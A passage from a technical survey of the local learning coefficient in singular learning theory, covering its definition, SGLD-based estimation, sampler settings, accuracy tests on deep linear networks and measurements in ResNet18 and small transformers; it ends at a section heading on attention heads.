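Suppose $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss $L$, and let $B$ be a closed ball around it that contains no point with a lower loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the settings in $B$ with $L(w)\le L(w^*)+\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon\to0$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda(w^*)}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m(w^*)-1}.$$

The exponent is the LLC. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use an equivalent formula:

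$$\lambda(w^*)=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}.$$

Halving the tolerated excess loss therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^{\lambda(w^*)}$, a reduction of $\lambda(w^*)$ bits. For an LLC of 10, the factor is 1,024.

The free-energy formula for a region also applies to $B$, with $\lambda(w^*)$ as the coefficient and $m(w^*)$ as the multiplicity. Unlike the volume law, it requires the prior to be positive at $w^*$ and $w^*$ to be at least as degenerate as every other setting in $B$ with the same loss. When $L$ is analytic, a small enough ball always meets the second condition, because the coefficient of a ball is the smallest of finitely many ratios from the resolution of singularities, and shrinking the ball discards the ratios that come from other points.

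Relatively finite variance must also hold inside the ball, and shrinking the ball does not guarantee it. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

The free-energy formula also assumes that the loss is a negative log likelihood of independent observations. The usual loss for a language model averages over overlapping stretches of the same text, which are not independent. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checks the effect on a small transformer trained on linear regression problems by comparing coefficient estimates from the usual loss with estimates from a proper likelihood. The checkpoints ranked in the same order under both, and the estimates were close except at the last checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher value.

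### Why a change of coordinates leaves it alone

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, as it does the global $\lambda$, because it multiplies the low-loss volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The change may alter the shape of the ball, but every small enough neighbourhood of $w^*$ gives the same exponent. The invariance holds only in the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$. Lau and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates can alter the volume at any fixed $\varepsilon$.

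Measures of curvature lack this invariance. Suppose a linear unit outputs $abx$, the true function is $x$, and the inputs have variance one, so that $K=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 turns the setting $(1,1)$ into $(10,\,0.1)$, which computes the same function. The trace of the Hessian is $a^2+b^2$ on the optimal set, so it rises from 2 to about 100, whereas the LLC is 1/2 at both settings.

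### What a point inherits from its neighbours

The loss $K=w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, $K$ grows like $w_2^4$ near the horizontal axis ($w_2=0$), which gives an LLC of 1/4. Near the vertical axis it grows like $w_1^2$, which gives 1/2. The origin lies on both axes and has the lower value, 1/4.

At the point $(0,b)$ on the vertical axis, any ball with a radius below $b$ gives 1/2. A larger ball reaches the horizontal axis and gives 1/4. A larger radius can never raise the value, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, because the most degenerate point in a region sets its coefficient. (This assumes that the larger ball still contains no point with a lower loss than $w^*$.)

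A more degenerate neighbour has an effect even when the ball excludes it. Consider the rectangle with $|w_1|\le1$ and $b\le w_2\le1$, which stays a distance $b$ away from the horizontal axis. The area with $K\le\varepsilon$ is

$$\begin{cases}4\varepsilon^{1/4}-2b-2\sqrt\varepsilon & \text{if }b^4\le\varepsilon\le1,\\[2pt] 2\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1/b-1) & \text{if }\varepsilon\le b^4.\end{cases}$$

The exact coefficient of the rectangle is 1/2, but with $b=0.01$, the slope of $\log V$ against $\log\varepsilon$ is 0.25 at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and settles at 0.5 only below $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. Any measurement has a finite tolerance, so it can reflect the degeneracy of points that don't affect the exact LLC at $w^*$.

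### Comparison with the Hessian and with flatness

Researchers often describe a minimum by its Hessian or by its flatness. One way to measure flatness, common in work on PAC-Bayes bounds, is to add Gaussian noise to the weights and record the average rise in loss. For $K=w_1^2w_2^4$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measures at four optimal points are:

| Point $(w_1,w_2)$ | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | Average rise in $K$ under noise | LLC |
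|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.000003 | 1/4 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 1/4 |
| $(0,0.1)$ | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.00001 | 1/2 |
| $(0,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0.0106 | 1/2 |

The trace differs by a factor of 10,000 between two points with the same LLC. Hoogland and colleagues stress that the LLC does not measure curvature and advise against thinking of a low LLC as a broad basin.

The rank differs between the two axes in this example, but it doesn't depend on the higher-order terms. At the origin it is the same for $w_1^2w_2^4$ as for $w_1^4+w_2^4$, which has a different LLC there, 1/2.

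Some earlier work measured flatness by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which comes from the Laplace approximation. The determinant is zero at all four points, so this measure is undefined. Dropping the zero eigenvalues fixes this when the optimal set is smooth and the loss curves upward in every direction away from the set. Lau and colleagues note that even then, curvature affects only the bounded term of the free energy, while the LLC is the coefficient of $\log n$.

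Gaussian noise ranks $(0,0.1)$ as flatter than $(1,0)$, the reverse of the ranking by LLC. Each ranking is right at its own scale. Draw a square of side 0.1 around each point and measure the share of it with $K\le\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Around $(0,0.1)$, LLC 1/2 | Around $(1,0)$, LLC 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 99% | 63% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 27% | 20% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 2.7% | 6.3% |

The point with the lower LLC has the larger share only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $3\times10^{-9}$, which corresponds to hundreds of millions of observations. So the LLC is the better measure of degeneracy, but curvature can still matter at realistic sample sizes.

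### When the weights are not at a minimum

The definition requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the population loss, but trained weights almost never are. Training reduces the loss on a finite sample and usually stops before reaching a minimum of that loss. Even the exact minimum of the training loss has an average excess population loss of about $d/(2n)$ in a regular model with a realizable truth. Researchers also apply the LLC to mid-training checkpoints, which are further from any minimum. Wang and colleagues list this mismatch first among the method's limitations.

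Away from a minimum, the exact definition is useless because it gives the same exponent for every network. If the loss slopes at $w^*$, part of every ball around $w^*$ has a lower loss, so $V(\varepsilon)$ doesn't shrink to zero and the exponent is always 0. Wang and colleagues use a definition that counts only settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L(w^*)$ in either direction. Those settings form a thin slab whose thickness is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the exponent is always 1.

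An estimate made at the end of training can represent the local learning coefficient of a nearby minimum. To support this, Hoogland and colleagues cite tests by Lau and colleagues on models with known coefficients. The sampling estimator recovered the right value both at hand-constructed minima and at weights found by SGD, although the SGD weights may not have been minima.

That reading is less plausible in the middle of training, when there may be no minimum nearby. A sampler started there should drift towards lower loss, but Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates once they added a strong enough pull towards $w^*$, and they cite similar experience with the superposition model of Chen and colleagues. They suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of a different loss function, one that has a critical point at the current weights. They don't say what this function would be, so the suggestion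 can't yet be tested.

Stability is weak evidence because a strong enough pull toward $w^*$ will stabilize almost any estimate. When $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss, a very strong pull confines the samples to a small Gaussian cloud around it, and the estimate is then proportional to the trace of the Hessian, one of the measures that the LLC is meant to improve on.

Another solution is to change the cost function. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of parameter settings whose outputs stay close, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to those of the trained network. This divergence is zero at $w^*$ and never negative, so $w^*$ is always a minimum and no pull is needed. The trained network in effect takes the place of the true distribution, so the truth is realizable by construction, which also implies relatively finite variance.

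The exact exponent of this new loss can still be misleading. For example, the tanh unit $a\tanh(bx)$ has a positive definite Fisher information matrix at $(0.1,\,0.1)$, so the exponent there is 1, as in any regular model with two parameters. But the setting $(0.05,\,0.2)$ gives almost the same function. With standard normal inputs and noise of variance one, the divergence between the two is about $6\times10^{-8}$, so distinguishing them would take more than ten million observations. At any smaller sample size, the unit has one effective direction instead of two.

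For a trained network, the estimated LLC is best read as a finite-scale measurement of how fast the low-loss volume near the current weights shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases, over the range of tolerances the sampler explores. It should approach the exact LLC when $w^*$ is near a minimum and the tolerance is small enough. The inherited degeneracy in the example above is an error when estimating the exact LLC, but it is a real feature of the loss landscape at that scale.

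### Restricting the weights or changing the data

The LLC gives one number for the whole network. Wang and colleagues define refined versions for studying a part of it, such as a single attention head, a transformer component that moves information between positions in a text. Split the weights into those of a component $C$, written $v$, and all the others, written $u$. Hold $u$ at its trained value $u^*$ and choose a data distribution $q'$, with population loss $L'$. The refined coefficient $\lambda(w^*;C,q')$ is the exponent of the volume

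$$\mathrm{vol}\{v\text{ near }v^*:\;L'(u^*,v)\le L'(u^*,v^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

The refined LLC of a component $C$ on a data distribution $q'$ is called weight-refined when $q'$ is the training distribution, and data-refined when $C$ is the whole network. When both are true, it is the ordinary LLC. To estimate it, the sampler varies only the weights in $C$ and computes the loss on data from $q'$.

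The coefficients of the parts need not add up to the coefficient of the whole. For $K=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ at $(1,1)$, each weight has a refined coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed, and the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2. For $K=a^2b^2$ at the origin, fixing either weight at zero makes $K$ zero for every value of the other, so both refined coefficients are 0, while the pair has a coefficient of 1/2.

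A component can have a higher coefficient than the whole network. Let $K=(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2-w_4)^2$. Near the origin the optimal set is a smooth surface, and the LLC is 1/2. With $w_4$ fixed at zero, $K$ becomes the fourth power of the distance from the origin in three dimensions, so the LLC for the first three weights is 3/4. These weights can move more freely when $w_4$ can compensate for them. A weight-refined LLC therefore measures how tightly the loss constrains a component when the rest of the network is held fixed, not the component's share of the total.

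Changing the data can make weights irrelevant. A linear regression on two independent inputs has an LLC of 1. If the second input is always zero in the new data, its weight has no effect and the data-refined LLC is 1/2.

Suppose $q'$ is one part of the training distribution, such as its computer code, and the network fits the whole distribution perfectly. The excess loss on code is then at most a constant multiple of the excess loss on all the data, so the exact LLC can't be higher on code. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect and estimate higher values on code for attention heads that specialize in it. Such an increase must come from the network's imperfect fit or the finite scale of the measurement. The imperfect fit also weakens the definition, because weights trained on a mixture of data are even less likely to be at a minimum of the loss on one part of it.

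## Estimating the local learning coefficient by stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling

A trained network has too many weights for anyone to measure the low-loss volume around it directly. Lau and colleagues therefore adapt Watanabe's criterion WBIC. They sample weights near the trained setting $w^*$, record how far the average loss rises above the loss at $w^*$, and multiply that rise by a known constant:

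$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\langle L_n(w)\rangle-L_n(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The average is over the distribution proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The first term in the exponent gives the tempered posterior used in WBIC. Under this posterior, the total loss exceeds its minimum by about $\lambda/\beta$ on average. The second term is a Gaussian pull towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$. It replaces the ball in the definition of the LLC, because confining a sampler to a ball is difficult.

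Suppose $n=50{,}000$ and the average loss of the samples is 0.05 above the loss at $w^*$. Then $\log n=10.82$ and $n\beta=4{,}621$, so $\hat\lambda=4{,}621\times0.05\approx231$. Because the loss difference is multiplied by $n\beta$, an error of just 0.001 in the average loss changes the estimate by 4.6.

A theorem of Watanabe shows that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased when samples are confined to a compact neighbourhood and $\beta$ is a constant divided by $\log n$. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the theorem doesn't cover the Gaussian pull, because the pull doesn't confine samples to a compact neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the pull gives the right coefficient under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. A fixed $\gamma$ can't be enough in general, because it multiplies the posterior in a distant region by a constant factor,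 and with enough data a lower loss or a lower coefficient there outweighs that factor. In practice the estimate stays local partly because the sampler doesn't run long enough to leave the neighbourhood.

### Langevin steps on minibatches

Langevin dynamics draws samples by moving downhill on the loss and adding random noise at every step. With infinitely small steps and the right balance between the two, the path visits each region in proportion to its probability. SGLD, short for stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, uses finite steps and computes the gradient on a random batch of $m$ examples:

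$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac\epsilon2\Big[\gamma(w^*-w_t)-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t)\Big]+\eta_t .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $L_m$ is the average loss on the batch, and $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. One step costs about as much as a step of SGD. The whole procedure is:

1. Compute $L_n(w^*)$ on all the data.
2. Start several independent chains at $w^*$.
3. At each step, draw a batch, record its loss at the current weights, and apply the update.
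4. Discard the early part of each chain, the burn-in, during which the loss is still rising.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.
6. Average the results over the chains and check how much they differ.

Recording batch losses saves computation, since the update needs them anyway, but it adds noise. If the per-example loss has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 300 recorded batches of 2,048 examples has a standard error of about 0.0013, which corresponds to 5.9 in $\hat\lambda$ at $n=50{,}000$. Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and go through it in fixed batches, which should cancel most of this error over complete passes.

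### What the settings do

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\epsilon$ | The chain hasn't spread out by the end, and $\hat\lambda$ is too low | $\hat\lambda$ is too high, or the chain diverges |
| Pull $\gamma$ | The chain can wander into other regions | The pull hides flat directions, and $\hat\lambda$ is too low |
| Multiplier $n\beta$ | The samples spread over a wide region | Errors in the average loss grow |
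| Batch size $m$ | Gradient noise spreads the samples too far | Each step costs more |
| Chain length | $\hat\lambda$ is too low | The run costs more, and the chain has more time to wander |

A single coordinate with $K=\tfrac12hw^2$ shows the size of these effects. Its exact contribution to the LLC is 1/2 for any positive curvature $h$. A perfect sampler with pull $\gamma$ gives

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma/(n\beta)}.$$

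With $n=50{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$, a direction counts almost fully if $h$ is well above 0.0002. With $\gamma=100$, the cutoff is 0.02. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of $\gamma$ to $n\beta$, so a higher temperature makes flat directions count less, just as a stronger pull does.

Finite steps have the opposite effect. With total curvature $a=n\beta h+\gamma$, the update multiplies the variance of $w$ by $1/(1-\epsilon a/4)$, which is an 11% increase at $\epsilon a=0.4$ and diverges at $\epsilon a=4$. The coordinate also takes a few multiples of $1/(\epsilon a)$ steps to spread out fully. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest direction that matters determines how long the chain must be.

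Batch noise adds to the injected noise. If one coordinate of the gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ between examples, the ratio of batch-noise variance to injected-noise variance in that coordinate is $\epsilon(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/(4m)$. This ratio is about 11% for $n=50{,}000$, $\beta=1/\log n$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, $m=500$ and $\sigma^2=1$. Halving the step size or doubling the batch size halves the ratio.

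Published runs differ widely in what keeps the chain near the trained weights. For an image network, Lau and colleagues used $\epsilon=2\times10^{-7}$, $\gamma=1$ and 3,000 steps. A flat coordinate then moves by about $\sqrt{3{,}000\,\epsilon}=0.024$, and the $\gamma$ term, which pulls the chain back toward the trained weights, reduces this by well under 0.1%, so the chain length determines the size of the region sampled. For a small language model they used $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=100$, and the pull removes 5% of the displacement at every step. They also set $\beta$ to $1/\log100$, where 100 was the training batch size, instead of $1/\log n$. Estimates from runs with such different settings aren't on a common scale.

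### Calibrating a run

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. To choose it, they borrow a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which proposes the same kind of step as SGLD but accepts it only with a probability that corrects for the finite step size. SGLD accepts every step, so the probability serves only as a diagnostic. Lau and colleagues recommend computing it on about one step in twenty and aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

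Their advice for when acceptance falls outside that range is backwards. They recommend a larger step when acceptance is too low, but by their own explanation low acceptance means large numerical error, so the step should be smaller. Their formula also uses a different convention for $\epsilon$, so applying it to the update above requires replacing $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon/2$.

The acceptance target requires smaller steps as the network grows. For a Gaussian with $d$ equally curved coordinates, 90% acceptance requires $\epsilon a$ to be about $d^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 for a thousand coordinates and 0.002 for a hundred million. At a hundred million, the step inflates the variance by only 0.05%, so the rule is stricter than it needs to be, and the chain must be about 46 times as long as for a thousand coordinates.

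Researchers choose the number of steps by plotting the loss along the chain. If the chain starts at a minimum, the loss should rise and then level off. If the loss is still rising at the end, even slowly, the estimated coefficient can be far too low, because the chain may still be spreading along flat directions. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in most of their experiments.

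### Negative estimates and chains that drift or diverge

Suppose the loss at $w^*$ is higher than at a nearby minimum by an amount $\Delta$. The samples settle around the minimum, and without the pull the estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda\approx\lambda-n\beta\Delta.$$

With 50,000 observations, a gap of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 46. The error is obvious if the true value is below 46, because the estimate is then negative, but a true value of 231 gives a plausible estimate of 185. A positive estimate therefore doesn't prove that $w^*$ was close enough to a minimum.

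A chain that starts at a true local minimum can also drift to a region with lower loss. Lau and colleagues list a smaller step, a shorter chain and a stronger pull as remedies, but the first two risk too little exploration and the third can drown out the loss. For bad cases they suggest keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, lowering $\epsilon$ gradually, and lengthening the chain until the loss levels off. (Elsewhere they say that extra steps cost only time, which holds only for a chain that stays put.)

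Another way to avoid negative estimates is to change the labels. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tracked linear networks during training and, at each checkpoint, replaced the training outputs with the network's own outputs. This makes every checkpoint a global minimum with zero loss, so the estimate can't be negative. The estimates rose as the networks moved from one loss plateau to the next. However, these estimates describe the complexity of the function the network computes at each checkpoint rather than the loss landscape of the original task.

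Using trained weights as $w^*$ means using the same data twice, which Lau and colleagues mention as a concern. In a regular model with noisy data, however, this reuse improves the estimate. At the exact minimum of the training loss, the estimator averages the correct value, $d/2$. At the true parameter it averages $(d/2)(1-\beta)$, which is 9% too low at $n=50{,}000$, because the training loss isn't minimal there.

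Chains can also diverge, and around a flat minimum this is more likely further out. For $K=w^4$, the downhill part of each step is $2\epsilon n\beta w^3$. Once $w^2$ exceeds $1/(\epsilon n\beta)$, the step overshoots zero and lands further away than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, this begins at $|w|=4.7$. The noise would eventually carry a chain that far from near zero, but almost never within a few thousand steps.

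Hitchcock and Hoogland survey the usual convergence proofs and find that they limit how fast the gradient can grow, typically to linear growth. The training loss of a linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly and the typical proofs don't apply. They also cite a proof that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges under faster growth. They call it an open theoretical problem to explain why short chains still recover useful local information.

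### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Without a proof, the case for the estimator rests on models whose coefficients are known. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact learning coefficient, and compared it with the estimate at the weights that generated the data. They used $\gamma=1$ and batches of 500, and retuned the sampler for each size of network:

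| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Step size | Steps | $n$ | Networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

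The estimates followed the exact values across all six sizes, both at the true weights and at weights found by 50,000 steps of SGD. The relative errors appear only as plots, with no average or maximum stated. Some chains diverged and were left out of the results. Lau and colleagues, who report the same experiments, count 600 runs including failures. If that means 100 runs for each size, 46 are missing at the largest size, though limited computing time may explain some of the missing runs.

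This test is good evidence that the method can work in very high dimensions, and much better evidence than a test on two-parameter toy models. But it is easier in one respect than a test on a real network, and in another it puts the estimator at a slight disadvantage.

Estimating the local learning coefficient is easier when the labels contain no noise. The true weights $w^*$ fit every example perfectly, so each example's gradient is zero there and batch noise is small nearby. The training loss also can't fall below its value at $w^*$, which rules out negative estimates.

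The comparison is unfair because it sets a local estimate against the global coefficient. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close but don't know that they are. Take two 100×100 matrices, one invertible and one of rank 50, a combination their random procedure can produce. Changing the rank-50 matrix alone can produce any change in the product, so the LLC is half of 10,000, or 5,000. The global coefficient for a true matrix of rank 50 is 4,687.5, so a perfect estimate of the LLC would appear 6.7% too high. With ten matrices, one of rank 50 and the rest invertible, it would appear 12.7% too high.

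A separate experiment tested minibatches on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. SGLD with batches of 32 agreed with MALA on full gradients for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and took far less computation. Both samplers used the same estimator, so the comparison can't detect an error in the estimator itself.

A newer test went badly. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran SGLD on their two-parameter polynomial networks, with $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, five chains and 10,000 steps. For squared activations they found:

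| Depth | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every completed estimate was too low, including those for higher powers, and the largest configurations became numerically unstable. They caution that they used one fixed choice of settings. These settings look poor for this problem, because a free coordinate moves only about 0.3 in 10,000 steps, and the loss at depth five, which has degree 62 in the matrix entries, is almost exactly flat at that distance. A longer chain would probably do better. But someone who didn't know the exact answer could easily have accepted these runs, because the loss looks level when a chain is on a plateau.

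### Preconditioned and other samplers

Ordinary SGLD uses the same step size for every weight. If one direction is 10,000 times as steep as another, a step small enough for the steep direction makes the chain explore the shallow one 10,000 times as slowly. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. In the update above, $\epsilon$ becomes $A\epsilon$ for a matrix $A$, and the variance of the noise must change by the same factor for the chain to sample the intended distribution.

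Furman and Lau used a preconditioner $A$ to test whether the estimate stays the same when a ReLU network is rescaled without changing its function. The estimate stayed constant across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. However, they set $A$ by hand from the known rescaling, and with the right $A$ the sampler repeats the original chain in new coordinates, apart from the pull. The experiment confirms that the invariance is achievable, but in practice the right $A$ is unknown and has to be estimated during sampling.

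RMSProp, a common training method, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where that average is large. SGLD can set its step sizes the same way, which is called RMSProp preconditioning. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five common samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning recovered the local geometry best. They also improved on the earlier benchmark by constructing weights with different known LLCs inside the same network, so a sampler can no longer score well just by distinguishing large architectures from small ones.

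The benchmark gives users a sensible default, but it includes only linear networks. Furman and Lau leave open how accurate the estimates are for nonlinear networks.

### The cost at billions of parameters

Each run on a linear network took less than 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU. Both accuracy tests stop at about 100 million parameters, so the compute needed for larger models has to be calculated. Estimating the coefficient for the small language model took 20 chains of 200 draws. With batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is 410 million tokens. SGLD, like training, takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For a model with a billion parameters, one estimate would therefore take about $2.5\times10^{18}$ operations, or five and a half hours on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed.

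If that model trained on 20 billion tokens, one estimate takes 2% as much compute as the training run, and following the LLC over 100 checkpoints takes twice as much compute as training. The settings may not carry over, either. In the linear networks, the step size fell 25-fold between the smallest and largest sizes while the number of steps rose only fivefold, so the sampler explored the largest networks least.

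Numerical precision is another obstacle. At $\epsilon=2\times10^{-8}$ the noise in each step is about 0.00014. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large-scale training, neighbouring numbers near 0.1 are 0.0005 apart, so rounding would erase most of the noise. The sampler needs to store the weights at higher precision, along with a copy of $w^*$ and, for RMSProp, the running averages.

### Absolute values and rankings

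Lau and colleagues had no exact values to calibrate against for their image networks. They recommend comparing networks only within a shared context and with the same sampler settings, in the hope that an error common to all the estimates does not change their order.

That works if the networks have similar curvature. If they don't, $\gamma$ can decide the order. Suppose one network has 100 directions with curvature 0.01 and another has 60 directions with curvature 1, all other directions being exactly flat. At $n=50{,}000$ a perfect sampler gives:

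| Pull $\gamma$ | 100 shallow directions (exact LLC 50) | 60 steep directions (exact LLC 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 41.1 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 29.4 |

Although the settings are identical within each row, the last row has the order wrong. The same error can occur during a single training run, because curvature changes as a network learns.

For the polynomial networks, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' estimates fall with depth, as they should. But at depth two, the estimate is lower for cubed activations (0.081) than for fourth powers (0.093), while the exact coefficient is higher (0.188 compared with 0.150).

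A ranking of estimates is more trustworthy than an absolute value only if it holds when the sampler settings change. A reasonable check is to repeat the comparison over a range of $\gamma$, $\epsilon$ and chain lengths and report how often the order changes. Trusting an absolute value requires a stronger argument, which currently exists mainly for linear networks sampled at or near a known minimum.

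## Measurements of the local learning coefficient in trained networks

The exact LLC is not known for image classifiers, transformers or game-playing agents, so researchers can only check whether their estimates change along with something else they can observe, such as test accuracy or the network's internal structure. A match is stronger evidence if the estimate indicated the structure before anyone had found it, and weaker if a quantity that is easier to compute, such as the trace of the Hessian, would have shown the same thing. Most of these measurements come from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and its collaborators. The networks are small, with at most about 11 million parameters.

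### An image classifier under different training settings

The largest network is ResNet18, a convolutional network that Lau and colleagues trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They changed one setting of SGD at a time: the learning rate, the batch size, or the momentum (the share of the previous step that carries over into the next). A higher learning rate, a smaller batch and a higher momentum were each associated with a lower LLC estimate and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to distinguish between them. The results for learning rate and batch size were similar with and without momentum. A stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, was also associated with a lower LLC estimate.

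Lau and colleagues tested whether these settings push a network towards simpler solutions. Practitioners already knew that the settings can improve test accuracy, so the LLC results matched a known pattern. The experiment can't show whether a lower LLC itself goes with better generalization, because the training setting could be changing both. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) documents this problem for a different pair of quantities. Across a sweep of training runs, a proxy for generalization appeared strongly related to the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, but the relationship collapsed once the analysis controlled for the learning rate, which had produced most of it. The equivalent check for ResNet18 would compare networks trained with identical settings.

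The sampler settings allow a simpler explanation, that the estimates reflect curvature. Lau and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with $\epsilon=2\times10^{-7}$. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\beta=1/\log n$, a quadratic direction of curvature $h$ adds only $\tfrac12(1-e^{-2.8h})$ to the estimate by the end of the chain, instead of the full 1/2.

| Curvature $h$ | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to the exact LLC |
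|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.5 |

The LLC estimate is nearly proportional to curvature in shallow directions. If a higher learning rate leads SGD to flatter minima, both the estimate and the Hessian trace fall, even if the exact LLC stays the same. The trace takes little compute to estimate. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* used 30 random probes and got a standard error of 3% to 5%. Since the ordinary trace depends on how the weights are scaled, a fair comparison could use the version of the Hessian in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), which adapts to the size of the weights. In their main comparison, Lau and colleagues plot the LLC beside test accuracy and training loss, with no measure of curvature.

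### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training runs into stages, in a paper first titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. In-context learning is a transformer's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later parts, without any change to its weights. They trained two models:

- The language model has about 3 million parameters, in two layers of eight attention heads. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the Pile, a large public collection.
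- The regression model has about 50,000 parameters. Each input is a list of pairs $(x,y)$ from a randomly chosen linear function with added noise, and the model predicts $y$ for the latest $x$.

They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off on a logarithmic time scale. Then they looked for changes in the models that coincided with these stages.

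| Stage | Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | Learns to predict zero, the best guess without context |
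| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns from the context |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000 to 320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None |

An induction head predicts the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It depends on a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends to the token just before the current one.

Some matches are close. The language model's predictions were nearest to simple two-token statistics around the boundary between LM1 and LM2, and the regression model's average squared prediction reached its minimum slightly after the end of LR1. Others are looser. The heads that later form the induction circuit started working together during LM2, before the stages listed for the circuit in the table.

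The boundaries came from the LLC curve alone, and other random seeds gave similar divisions, which both count in the method's favour. But Catherine Olsson and colleagues had already described the induction circuit in 2022, and Hoogland and colleagues chose the same architecture to allow a comparison. They also tried many measures of structure and behaviour, which makes it easier to find one that changes in a given stage. The results are good evidence that the LLC responds to large changes inside a transformer, but weaker evidence that it can find changes nobody is looking for. The two final stages still have no interpretation.

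The LLC fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. The theory's standard example, a Bayesian transition in which the loss falls and the LLC rises, doesn't cover these stages. A partial explanation for the regression model is that many weights in its final normalization layer shrink to zero during LR3 and LR4, and the output then stops depending on many other parameters. The cause of the fall in LM3 is unclear, and Hoogland and colleagues describe a full theoretical account of such stages as an open problem.

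Results are mixed on whether Hessian statistics, which take less compute than the LLC, work as well. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues report that Hessian statistics don't show the clear boundaries that the LLC does. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC provides information beyond curvature, but it comes from one small model. In the grokking experiments of Cullen and colleagues, the Hessian trace followed the transition about as well as the LLC did.

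### What refined coefficients found in attention heads

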